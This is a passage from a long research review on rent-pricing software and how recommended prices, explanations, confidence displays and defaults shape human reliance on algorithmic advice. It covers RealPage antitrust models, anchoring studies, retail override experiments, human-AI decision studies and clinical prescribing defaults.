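No firm would pay for an algorithm that charged the joint-profit price, so the vendor doesn't recommend it. At average demand, two firms charging $130 would each earn $5,760 before the fee, but a firm that declined the algorithm and charged $94 against its rival's $130 would earn $7,056. Making prices vary more with demand doesn't create the same incentive to undercut, since a firm without the algorithm can't tell when demand is strong. In the model, buyers are still worse off when prices vary more around the same average.

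The result depends on how the vendor charges. Harrington ruled out fees tied to the firms' profits, partly because a vendor paid that way would want the joint-profit price. A revenue share has a similar effect in the example, where a vendor taking 1% of both firms' revenue would earn the most if both charged $125. Wheelhouse doesn't necessarily recommend such prices, since a host who followed them could lose bookings to neighbors who didn't.

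The result also depends on demand varying enough. If demand varies little, the vendor does best by selling to only one firm, and average prices rise because the rival raises its price in response to the buyer's higher price. Higher average prices with a single buyer were the central finding of Harrington's *Third Party Pricing Algorithm and the Intensity of Competition* (2020), which the 2022 paper replaced.

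This model does not explain why a vendor would care about refusals, because its firms can't refuse a price. Harrington and Ortner (2025) let them refuse in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, where many firms deal with the vendor repeatedly. The vendor still wants wide price swings, which are good for its customers as a group, but each customer would do better by departing from them. In the example above, when demand is strong and the rival charges $104, a firm that charged $96 would earn $7,408 instead of $7,352. When demand is weak, it would rather charge $61 than the recommended $54.

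The vendor prevents overrides by denying future service to any firm that makes one. The threat works best on firms that care about future profits, since a firm that cared only about today's profit would accept only the prices it would have chosen itself. The average price again stays at the competitive level, and the vendor can charge a higher fee when it is easier to make firms comply.

This gives the vendor a reason to want its prices accepted that is different from the case for discipline. In the argument about nervous managers, an override hurts the landlord who makes it, but in the model it helps that landlord at the expense of the vendor's other customers. A vendor could describe both kinds of override as a lack of discipline.

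The model describes RealPage poorly in other respects. In the model, customers accept every recommendation, while landlords accepted 40 to 50% under RealPage's own rule. Harrington and Ortner quote those figures and conclude that economists need a theory in which firms accept only some recommendations. RealPage's alleged refusal procedure also did not include the model's threat to withdraw the service. The model also assumes a single vendor that observes demand perfectly and customers who know how its algorithm works. The paper discloses that a defendant in private litigation over such a company had retained Harrington, and states that nobody connected with the litigation funded or reviewed the work.

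The finding about average prices does not settle the matter among economists. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, warns that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level even if its customers don't know it is doing so. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, found that when a common vendor is allowed to use rivals' data, prices respond more strongly to changes in demand and move more closely together.

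### Records that would reveal the incentive

The way a vendor sets staff bonuses would be the most direct evidence of what it wanted. If a manager refuses an increase and the building earns more as a result, an advisor whose bonus depends on the client's revenue gains by letting the refusal stand, but an advisor whose bonus depends on acceptance loses. The RealPage settlement bans rewarding staff for acceptance, but the ban does not show that RealPage had done so. The Department of Justice does not mention such rewards in its account of how RealPage raised acceptance.

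RealPage tracked acceptance, since an employee told landlords in May 2021 that it had grown by 11% over six months. But a company may track acceptance only to find faults in its model. If managers set each advisor an acceptance target, that would be stronger evidence that RealPage wanted acceptance for its own sake, especially if the target stayed the same in months when the forecasts were poor.

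Renewal records could show whether acceptance was worth money to the vendor apart from any benefit to the customer. If landlords who accepted more recommendations renewed more often than others with similar revenue growth, the vendor would have a reason to push for acceptance even where it did not raise the landlord's revenue. The comparison could mislead, because landlords who already trust the software are likely both to accept its prices and to renew. A vendor that had introduced bulk acceptance or auto-accept to some customers before others could avoid much of that problem by comparing the two groups' renewals.

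## How a displayed price changes a manager's own judgment

Advisors, commissions and slow refusal screens influence a manager who already has a price in mind. Anchoring, the pull of a displayed number on a person's judgment, changes the price the manager has in mind. Psychologists measured this effect long before landlords used pricing software, and one of the best-known experiments was about house prices.

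In 1987, Northcraft and Neale asked real estate agents and students to tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information except for the listing price, which the researchers varied. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The $30,000 difference in listing price therefore raised the average valuation by $14,550, or about 49% of the difference. Psychologists call this percentage the anchoring index. It would be 0% if the agents had ignored the listing price and 100% if their valuations had risen by the full $30,000.

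Experience seems to offer limited protection against anchoring. Both the students' and the agents' valuations rose with the listing price. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for real estate agents in a later experiment. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that negotiators who knew the property business often set aside pricing information that took effort to interpret and relied on the seller's asking price. The recommended rent is usually the easiest number to use on a pricing dashboard.

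Moving towards a displayed number is often sensible. A real listing price usually reflects something the seller knows about the house, and the agents could not tell that the one they saw was uninformative. A recommended rent should be more informative than a listing price, since the software calculates it from leasing records. Anchoring does harm when the manager moves her estimate further than the evidence justifies, or when she would have moved it just as far towards a bad number.

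A property manager also sees a recommendation every morning, and her earlier decisions affect what rent seems normal to her. Suppose she thinks $2,000 is the right rent, the software recommends $2,060, and she moves halfway, to $2,030. If she starts from $2,030 the next day and the recommendation has not changed, she again moves halfway, to $2,045, and the day after that to $2,052.50. Under RealPage's 1% rule, the first decision counts as a refusal and the other two as acceptances. In three days she has raised the rent by $52.50 of the recommended $60 without deciding that $2,060 was the right rent.

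The precision of the displayed price may also matter, since software tends to recommend odd amounts such as $2,063. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* summarizes earlier research in which more precise prices influenced amateurs more, while very precise ones could backfire with experts. A new employee might take the last $3 as a sign of careful calculation, while a veteran might find it silly. But that research concerned bargaining, where a person chose the odd price. Most people expect odd prices from a computer, so the findings may not apply to software.

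### A refusal that goes most of the way

Suppose a manager would have charged $1,900 for a one-bedroom apartment if she had never opened the dashboard. The software recommends $2,000, and she settles on $1,960. That is 2% below the recommendation, so it counts as a refusal. But she has moved most of the way towards the software's price:

(final price − own estimate) / (recommendation − own estimate) = ($1,960 − $1,900) / ($2,000 − $1,900) = 60%

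This is partial adjustment. On a twelve-month lease, the tenant would pay $720 more than if the manager had not seen the recommendation.

The same decision can look very different depending on the comparison. If yesterday's rent was $1,980, there are three ways to describe what she did:

| Compared with | What the manager did |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, $2,000 | Refused it and charged 2% less |
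| Yesterday's rent, $1,980 | Cut the rent by $20 when the software recommended raising it by $20 |
| Her own estimate, $1,900 | Moved 60% of the way to the software's price |

Under RealPage's alleged procedure, an advisor could have escalated this refusal to the manager's boss as a dispute over direction. To the advisor, the manager would have appeared to be resisting the software, even though it had raised her price by $60.

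A log normally contains the recommendation and yesterday's rent, but not the rent the manager would have set without seeing the recommendation. RealPage's acceptance rate therefore can't measure how far the recommendations moved managers who rejected them.

### Salespeople who named a price first

A company can learn what price a manager would set on her own by asking for it before showing the recommendation. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, did this at an American metals retailer, where 17 salespeople quoted prices to industrial customers. A salesperson first entered her own price for each item in a quote. The company then decided at random whether to email her a model's price, and she could keep her own price or change it. Salespeople in the control group received a similar email asking them to confirm or edit their prices, but without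 the model's price. This separated the effect of seeing the model's price from the effect of reviewing the quote a second time.

The model predicted what that salesperson would usually charge, not the most profitable price, so she was in effect comparing her price with her own habits. It based the prediction on her past decisions and on facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the identity of the customer.

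The experiment lasted eight business days and covered 4,142 pricing decisions:

| | Saw the model's price | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved her price towards the model's | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| Left her price alone | 76.3% | 81.2% |
| Moved her price the other way | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Customer accepted | 50.2% | 43.3% |
| Average gross profit per item | $105.11 | $94.16 |

Salespeople who saw the model's price moved towards it 19.5% of the time. Those who never saw it still did so 14.1% of the time, apparently because a second look was enough to correct some prices. The displayed price therefore accounted for only about 5 percentage points of the 19.5%, but someone relying on an ordinary log would have attributed all of it to the software.

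The effect was also much weaker than in the house experiment, since three quarters of the salespeople's prices did not change. Committing to a price first may have helped them resist the model's price. One salesperson did not expect to follow the model because they had already "considered everything there is to consider". Resisting the model keeps a salesperson's judgment independent, but it would reduce profits if the model were usually right.

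Profit per item was 11% higher when salespeople saw the model's price, mainly because more customers accepted the quote. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer attribute this to salespeople pricing closer to the model, especially where it recommended charging less. The model's main advantage was consistency. Salespeople tended to cut their margins after a successful day, and seeing the model's price reversed most of that effect. They were also less likely to follow the model at those times, when it may have been most useful.

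The size of the gain is less certain. Among items whose price the salesperson left unchanged, customers accepted 51.9% when the salesperson had seen the model's price and 45.4% in the control group. Customers usually accept or reject a whole quote, so a cut on one item could have helped to sell another. But showing the model's price increased the share of items with a changed price by only about 5 percentage points, while the share of items that customers accepted rose by almost 7. Price changes alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the increase. Chance alone would also produce a profit difference of this size about 3% of the time, and some of the difference may well be luck.

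### Giving the software the same weight every day

A manager who moves 60% of the way towards every recommendation relies on the software equally each time, but she should rely on it less when she has useful information that it lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people make this adjustment. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights each time, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61%.

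Applied to the apartment, the constant weight fails in both directions. Suppose the manager's own estimate is $1,900 on two mornings. On one, she has lowered it because the city has closed the street outside, and she is right. On the other, she is merely nervous about two empty apartments, and the software is right:

| | Street closed | Nervous about empty apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | $1,900 | $1,900 |
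| Software's recommendation | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Rent she sets | $1,960 | $1,960 |
| Best rent | $1,900 | $2,000 |
| Error | $60 too high | $40 too low |

The manager should have ignored the software's price on the first morning and accepted it on the second. Compromising between her price and the software's feels reasonable to her both times. Because the log entries are identical, a reviewer who looked only at prices could not tell that she relied on the software too much the first time and too little the second.

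Constant weighting also helps reconcile some findings that seem to conflict, because someone who always moves halfway towards advice will follow poor advice too far and good advice not far enough. The real estate agents moved about halfway towards a number that should have told them nothing, but people often move too little towards good advice. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people checking facts did not especially distrust an AI system but still underused its confident predictions, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgment.

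Agarwal and Moehring concluded that the best arrangement for fact-checking was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. With that arrangement, showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but case information that the AI lacked did.

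Neither result applies directly to rents. Someone can check whether a fact-checker's answer is right, but a landlord who rents an apartment at $1,960 never learns whether the same tenant would have paid $2,000. A manager therefore gets little practice at judging when to give the software more weight.

A manager can also misjudge how much new information a recommendation contains. If she wants to raise the rent because leasing is ahead of the forecast, she may treat the software's recommended increase as independent support, even though it reflects the same leases. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when a person with private information makes better decisions with an AI recommendation. One of the two main factors is how much the AI adds to what the person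 already knows. A recommendation that only repeats the manager's own evidence should barely increase her confidence.

Laboratory studies of pricing have tended to test whether people want an algorithm's help. In the 2025 experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, participants chose at the start of each period whether to receive recommendations. This makes it hard to isolate anchoring, because people who ask for a recommendation may already be more willing to follow one.

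### Managers at Zara who kept cutting prices

The Spanish fashion chain Zara is the best-documented case of managers often refusing price recommendations. Caro and Gallien developed software with Zara that recommended price cuts during clearance sales, and tested it in Belgium and Ireland in 2008 (*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, 2011). Clearance revenue rose by 5.8%, according to *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), a study of Zara's introduction of the software elsewhere.

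Each country's manager set prices every week. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the software but could override it. In franchise countries, where another company ran the stores, managers were free to ignore it. During the winter sale of 2010, managers in countries with Zara-owned stores used the recommended price 61.0% of the time, compared with 46.4% for franchise managers. Franchise managers set a lower price than the software recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Often the software recommended no change and the manager cut the price anyway.

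The managers seem to have kept following the rule they used before the software arrived, when they usually cut a price if the stock would not sell out by the end of the sale at the current pace. The software aimed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to prefer selling out. But the screen showed how long the stock would last as well as the recommended price, and each extra week the stock would last made a manager about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the software.

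The number of decisions had a less predictable effect. With each additional price to set within a product group, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, but franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The independent hotel managers studied by Garcia and colleagues probably copied recommendations more when they were busy. Some busy Zara managers apparently did the same, while others went back to their old rule, which also saved effort.

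In 2011 Zara began showing managers a revenue score on the screen, which made no measurable difference to acceptance. In 2012 it added each manager's own score from the same week a year earlier. Once managers could make that comparison, acceptance in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other countries.

Zara made each change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not run a randomized experiment. They used the countries where Zara owned the stores as a comparison group, although managers there had helped to improve the screen. Acceptance rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Part of this may be regression to the mean.

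Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's study supports RealPage's argument that people who can see unsold stock are too quick to cut prices, but it does not directly measure what the overrides cost. Revenue and acceptance of the software's prices had both risen by 2013, but other things may also have changed by then. They also note that they never saw the price a manager would have chosen without the software, so managers may have chosen some of the accepted prices anyway.

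Clearance pricing also differs from apartment pricing. Zara's rules did not let a price rise again during a sale, so a manager could not reverse a cut made too early. A landlord can raise the advertised rent the next day, although a tenant who has signed keeps the lower rent until the lease ends. The overrides that probably cost Zara money also gave many shoppers a lower price.

### When overrides add information

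*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested the value of overrides more directly, by letting merchants at a car-parts retailer override a data-driven tool for managing stock. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

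A plausible reason is that a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may have heard about the product from customers. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern in a large retailer's forecasts. Managers improved the forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make them worse when others in the company pressed for a particular answer.

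Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer reached a related conclusion by simulation. They estimated how customers would have responded to different prices for 11,621 later quotes. Using the model's price for every quote would have earned 4.9% more profit than using the salespeople's prices. A rule that sent each quote to the model or the salesperson, whichever seemed likely to do better, would have earned 7.8% more. These gains are estimates, and the same method overestimated the company's actual profit from the salespeople's prices by about 3%.

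| Setting | Overrides or human prices did better | They did worse | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts (Kesavan and Kushwaha) | Products with growing sales | Mature and declining products | Field experiment |
| Retail forecasts (*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*) | Little past data, or high uncertainty | Pressure from others, or misaligned incentives | Company records |
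| Metal quotes (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer) | Complex or unusual orders | Routine orders | Simulation |

Nobody has tested whether the same pattern holds for apartment rents. If it does, a manager's judgment should be most valuable in a new building, where the software has no leasing history and may have to rely on data from a similar building nearby, and least valuable for a routine rent change at a building with years of records.

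Some rare events, such as the closed street, are missing from the model's data. Psychologists call these "broken-leg" cases, after the example of a model that predicts well whether someone will go to the cinema but has no data on the leg he broke that morning. In the metals experiment, salespeople sometimes raised a price when the model recommended lowering it. Customers accepted 52% of those quoted items, compared with 26% in the control group. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer suggest that these salespeople had information that the model lacked. That is possible, but the comparison rests on only 44 items in one group and 42 in the other.

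The size of an override is a poor guide to its quality. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite research in which large adjustments to a forecast helped and small ones did not, while Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite other work in which only small departures were useful. Partial adjustment could explain some of this conflict, because a manager with excellent information may still move only partway from the recommendation and end up close to it.

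In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report two field experiments covering more than 700,000 products at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. In one experiment, Zalando used a forecast of profit margins to identify products on which managers' changes were likely to perform poorly, and blocked changes to those products' prices.

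A landlord could similarly block rent cuts that resemble past mistakes. But such a forecast depends on past data. The first time the city closes the street outside a building, the manager's rent cut might look like earlier cuts made out of nervousness, and the system would block it.

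## What explanations and confidence displays do to reliance

A vendor can leave the decision to the manager and help her judge each recommendation by giving the software's reasons or showing its confidence level, rather than blocking doubtful price changes as Zalando did. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance.

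Higher acceptance is not the same thing as more appropriate reliance. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, and 80 of them are better than the price the manager would otherwise charge:

| | No explanation | Explanation that persuades | Explanation that exposes errors | Manager accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted, of 80 | 60 | 68 | 70 | 80 |
| Bad recommendations accepted, of 20 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
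| Acceptance rate | 68% | 84% | 74% | 100% |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 72 | 72 | 86 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance by 16 points and leaves the number of right decisions at 72. Accepting every recommendation would produce more right decisions, so a manager's review is worthwhile only if she rejects more bad recommendations than good ones. But this count gives a $5 mistake the same weight as a $200 one, so the review might still be worthwhile if she caught only the few worst errors.

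### Explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers too

Designers hoped that people would notice bad advice if they could see the reasoning behind it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. An AI system suggested an answer and displayed its confidence. Some workers also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so nobody could do especially well by copying it.

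On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. On both the beer reviews and the exam questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly canceled.

On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes unaided and learned to discount it. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but they did not get significantly more questions right.

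More recent work with language models found a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight yes-or-no style questions each, with help from a system they called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which the participants did not know. The table shows how often they agreed with it:

| Theta's response | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
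|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose obscure questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers were unusually tempting, and the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. Links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but most of that benefit disappeared when Theta also gave an explanation.

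In the experiment closest to pricing, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people did a price classification task with AI support. Participants who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning correct judgments more often. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, so the link from attitudes to mistakes is less certain than an experimental result would be.

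The finding about responsibility could matter to a property manager who answers to an owner. If she accepts a bad price that came with an explanation, she can quote the explanation in her defense. Explanations might therefore make accepting a price safer for her without making the price better.

### Confidence scores help only if the person knows better

A confidence score could help a manager decide when to check more closely. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 72 online workers guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After making a guess, each worker could keep it or switch to a model's prediction. Some workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

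Workers who saw the model's confidence scores used the model more when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, they used it about equally often regardless of its confidence. The scores did not improve their final accuracy, however. The model was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so a low score encouraged them to use their own judgment where it was no better than the model's.

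A manager who knows something the software doesn't, such as that the city has closed the street, is in a stronger position to judge its recommendations. Zhang and colleagues simulated this advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling workers that they had this extra fact. This made little difference to how often workers followed the model, but the test was weak because including marital status improved the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. A follow-up experiment on explanations found no benefit, but it had just nine participants.

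Later studies differ on how much confidence scores affect reliance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence scores changed reliance significantly, while text and visual explanations had little effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer.

A display can also change people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was less so. An AI's certainty often doesn't track its accuracy, so the added confidence may not be justified. Bansal and colleagues, for example, had to correct their model's poorly calibrated scores before displaying them.

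### Making people decide first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analyzed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

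When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. The three slower designs together changed these rates to 48% and 27%. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the slower designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice.

Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, people found the ingredient 57% of the time with the slower designs and 56% with immediate advice, so they must have given fewer correct answers with the slower designs when the AI was right. The slower designs did not differ measurably from one another, so the study gives no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which means a vendor that chose its screen by asking customers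 which one they trusted could easily choose badly.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, cites a study of more serious decisions, in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric violence risk. Three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who least enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answers. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people who disagreed with an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching (odds ratio 0.58), even after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. A manager who enters her own price first may likewise hold on to a mistake.

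### The average effect is small

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly affected their combined performance.

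Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by about half a standard deviation. When the AI was better, adding a person worsened its results by about the same amount. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If that applies to setting rents, improving a manager's knowledge of the local market may improve her review more than redesigning the screen would.

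Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved task performance slightly. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. People weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of being right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, accepting the answer is easier.

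In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. On small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's path made no measurable difference to over-reliance. On large mazes, where finding the exit alone was tedious, the highlighted path reduced it. When the path was instead given as written directions, such as "left, up, right", people followed wrong advice about as often as with no explanation.

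Every wrong path in these experiments crossed a wall. In one version, the path turned blue after the crossing, and none of the 15 participants followed the wrong advice. The group was small, but the result makes sense because people are unlikely to choose a path they know is blocked. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

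Some of the language-model results fit this account. A few of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One, for instance, stated that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures that come to about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

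But sources help only if people look at them, and 189 of the 308 participants in the Theta experiment never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, although those who clicked may simply have been more careful.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help by making people question their own thinking, even when there is no obvious error. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that they reduced ordinary readers' mistakes about radiology reports even when the AI was wrong. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and unsure, explanations reduced over-reliance among people who dislike effortful thinking but increased it among those who enjoy it. It would be hard to design one pricing screen that suited both groups.

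### What a pricing screen would have to show

None of these experiments tested a property manager's dashboard, so applying them to one takes some guesswork. A manager can't check a recommended rent the way a person can check a maze solution, by seeing whether the path crosses a wall. But the recommendation does depend on facts that she can sometimes check faster than she could work out a price herself.

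In the imaginary building, the screen might show "leasing is ahead of forecast" as the reason for the increase to $2,060. That would reassure the manager but probably tell her nothing new. A list of the nine leases behind the recommendation, next to the six that the software had forecast, would be more useful. If a hospital took four of the nine in one morning for visiting nurses, she would know that ordinary demand was below the forecast. The screen should also list what the model has no data on, such as road closures, because the leases would not remind her of those.

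A demand curve can look more certain than it is. If the software's curve predicts eight leases at $2,060 but the building has never charged that rent, the prediction is a guess. The manager could see this if the chart marked the rents at which people had signed leases. The chart should also show how many apartments the software is trying to fill. If the manager has just heard that two more tenants are leaving, there are ten apartments to fill instead of eight, and the same curve gives a rent of $2,000.

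A market-range chart might show that comparable apartments rent for $1,950 to $2,200. Both the recommended $2,060 and the current $2,000 fall inside that range, so the chart doesn't help her choose between them. To find an error, she would need to see the individual buildings, their advertised rents and the date of each figure. She might know that the $2,200 building is offering a month free on a twelve-month lease, which lowers its effective rent to about $2,017. Public advertised rents would be enough for this check. Competitors' private data might make it more accurate, but using that data would bring back the problem at the center of the antitrust cases.

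A confidence band is the hardest of the four to get right. Suppose the screen shows $2,060 with a likely range of $1,980 to $2,140. Unlike the researchers in the income experiment, a landlord has no right answer to compare this range with. A forecast of leases signed is easier to check, and the screen could report that it was within one lease of the actual number in seven of the last ten similar months. The band should widen when the building's circumstances are new to the model, but it can't widen in response to something the model has no data on, such as the street closure.

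### From online tasks to daily work

Most of the detailed findings here come from online workers doing short tasks for small payments. The maze participants usually earned $4 for 20 minutes, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not represent how people use AI in practice.

A property manager could rely on recommendations more or less than the participants in these experiments did. She knows more about her building than an online worker knows about a stranger's income, and she may care more about being right. The maze results suggest that higher stakes would make her more careful, but if her pay does not depend on the rent, she may be closer to the people who earned one cent. Participants could also refuse a recommendation without giving a reason or facing consequences, while RealPage allegedly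 required a written reason and might take the matter to her boss. A clearer explanation could therefore help her see that a price is wrong without leading her to refuse it.

Study participants answered between 8 and 50 questions in a sitting, while a manager sees similar recommendations every morning for years. Managers may come to ignore a warning that works on the first day, as clinicians do with alerts in clinical software. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after each answer whether they were right, which may be how those judging book reviews learned to discount the AI. A property manager seldom gets that kind of feedback.

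## Defaults, alerts and override reasons in clinical ordering software

Clinicians who order drugs on a computer see the same kinds of prompts every working day, often for years. The ordering software can fill in a quantity in advance, interrupt the order with a warning, ask for a written reason or block the order altogether. Researchers have tested all four on doctors and nurses treating real patients, sometimes assigning clinics or clinicians at random. Unlike pricing decisions, many drug orders fall under a guideline, so researchers can tell whether a change in prescribing was an improvement.

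*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of warnings that appear while a clinician is prescribing, and 58 of the studies reported an improvement. Randomized trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the weaker studies that compared prescribing before and after a change (50 of 56). Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal differences, which matter for drugs such as antibiotics. Seven studies also reported better results for patients, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays.

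### Preselected quantities

Hospitals can set the number of tablets that their ordering software fills in by default on a prescription. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a randomized trial at 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments, covering 21,331 prescriptions for opioid painkillers. A default of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. This measure would miss reductions that stayed above 10 tablets, such as from 30 to 20. The trial found no significant difference in patients' use of health services, so there was no sign that smaller prescriptions sent many people back for more treatment.

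A hospital can also leave the quantity field blank, as in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, where prescribers who had been starting from 20 tablets had to enter a number themselves. The average prescription shrank by 15%, equivalent to three tablets from a prescription of 20, and the hospital dispensed about 3,200 fewer tablets over four months. Emergency department staff such as nurse practitioners changed the most. Surgical residents showed no significant change, perhaps because 20 tablets suited their patients or because they had become used to prescribing 20.

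That study compared prescriptions before and after the change, so part of the decline could have happened anyway. Opioid prescribing had been falling for other reasons, and *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* had to allow for this trend. It found that a new default brought prescribing closer to national recommendations at a site where few prescriptions had followed them, but made no significant difference at a site where most already did. The default reduced typing at both sites, so at the second site it saved clinicians effort without measurably changing their decisions. A vendor could fairly make the same claim about a button that accepts a list of sensible prices.

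Prescribed quantities tend to move towards the default, whether or not it is appropriate. The evidence suggests that a default of 20 tablets raised quantities and a default of 10 lowered them. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* reviewed eight articles on defaults, six of which reported lower doses. Even a reduced default can be too high. In one study described in the review, 58% of patients used half or less of their medication.

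Defaults also affect which drug a patient receives. When a drug has a generic version, the record typically starts with the generic unless the prescriber asks for the brand, according to *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*. Few clinicians have a reason to change it, because the two versions are supposed to be equivalent. An apartment manager may have more reason to change a default rent, because $2,000 and $2,060 are not equivalent.

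### Writing a reason in the patient's record

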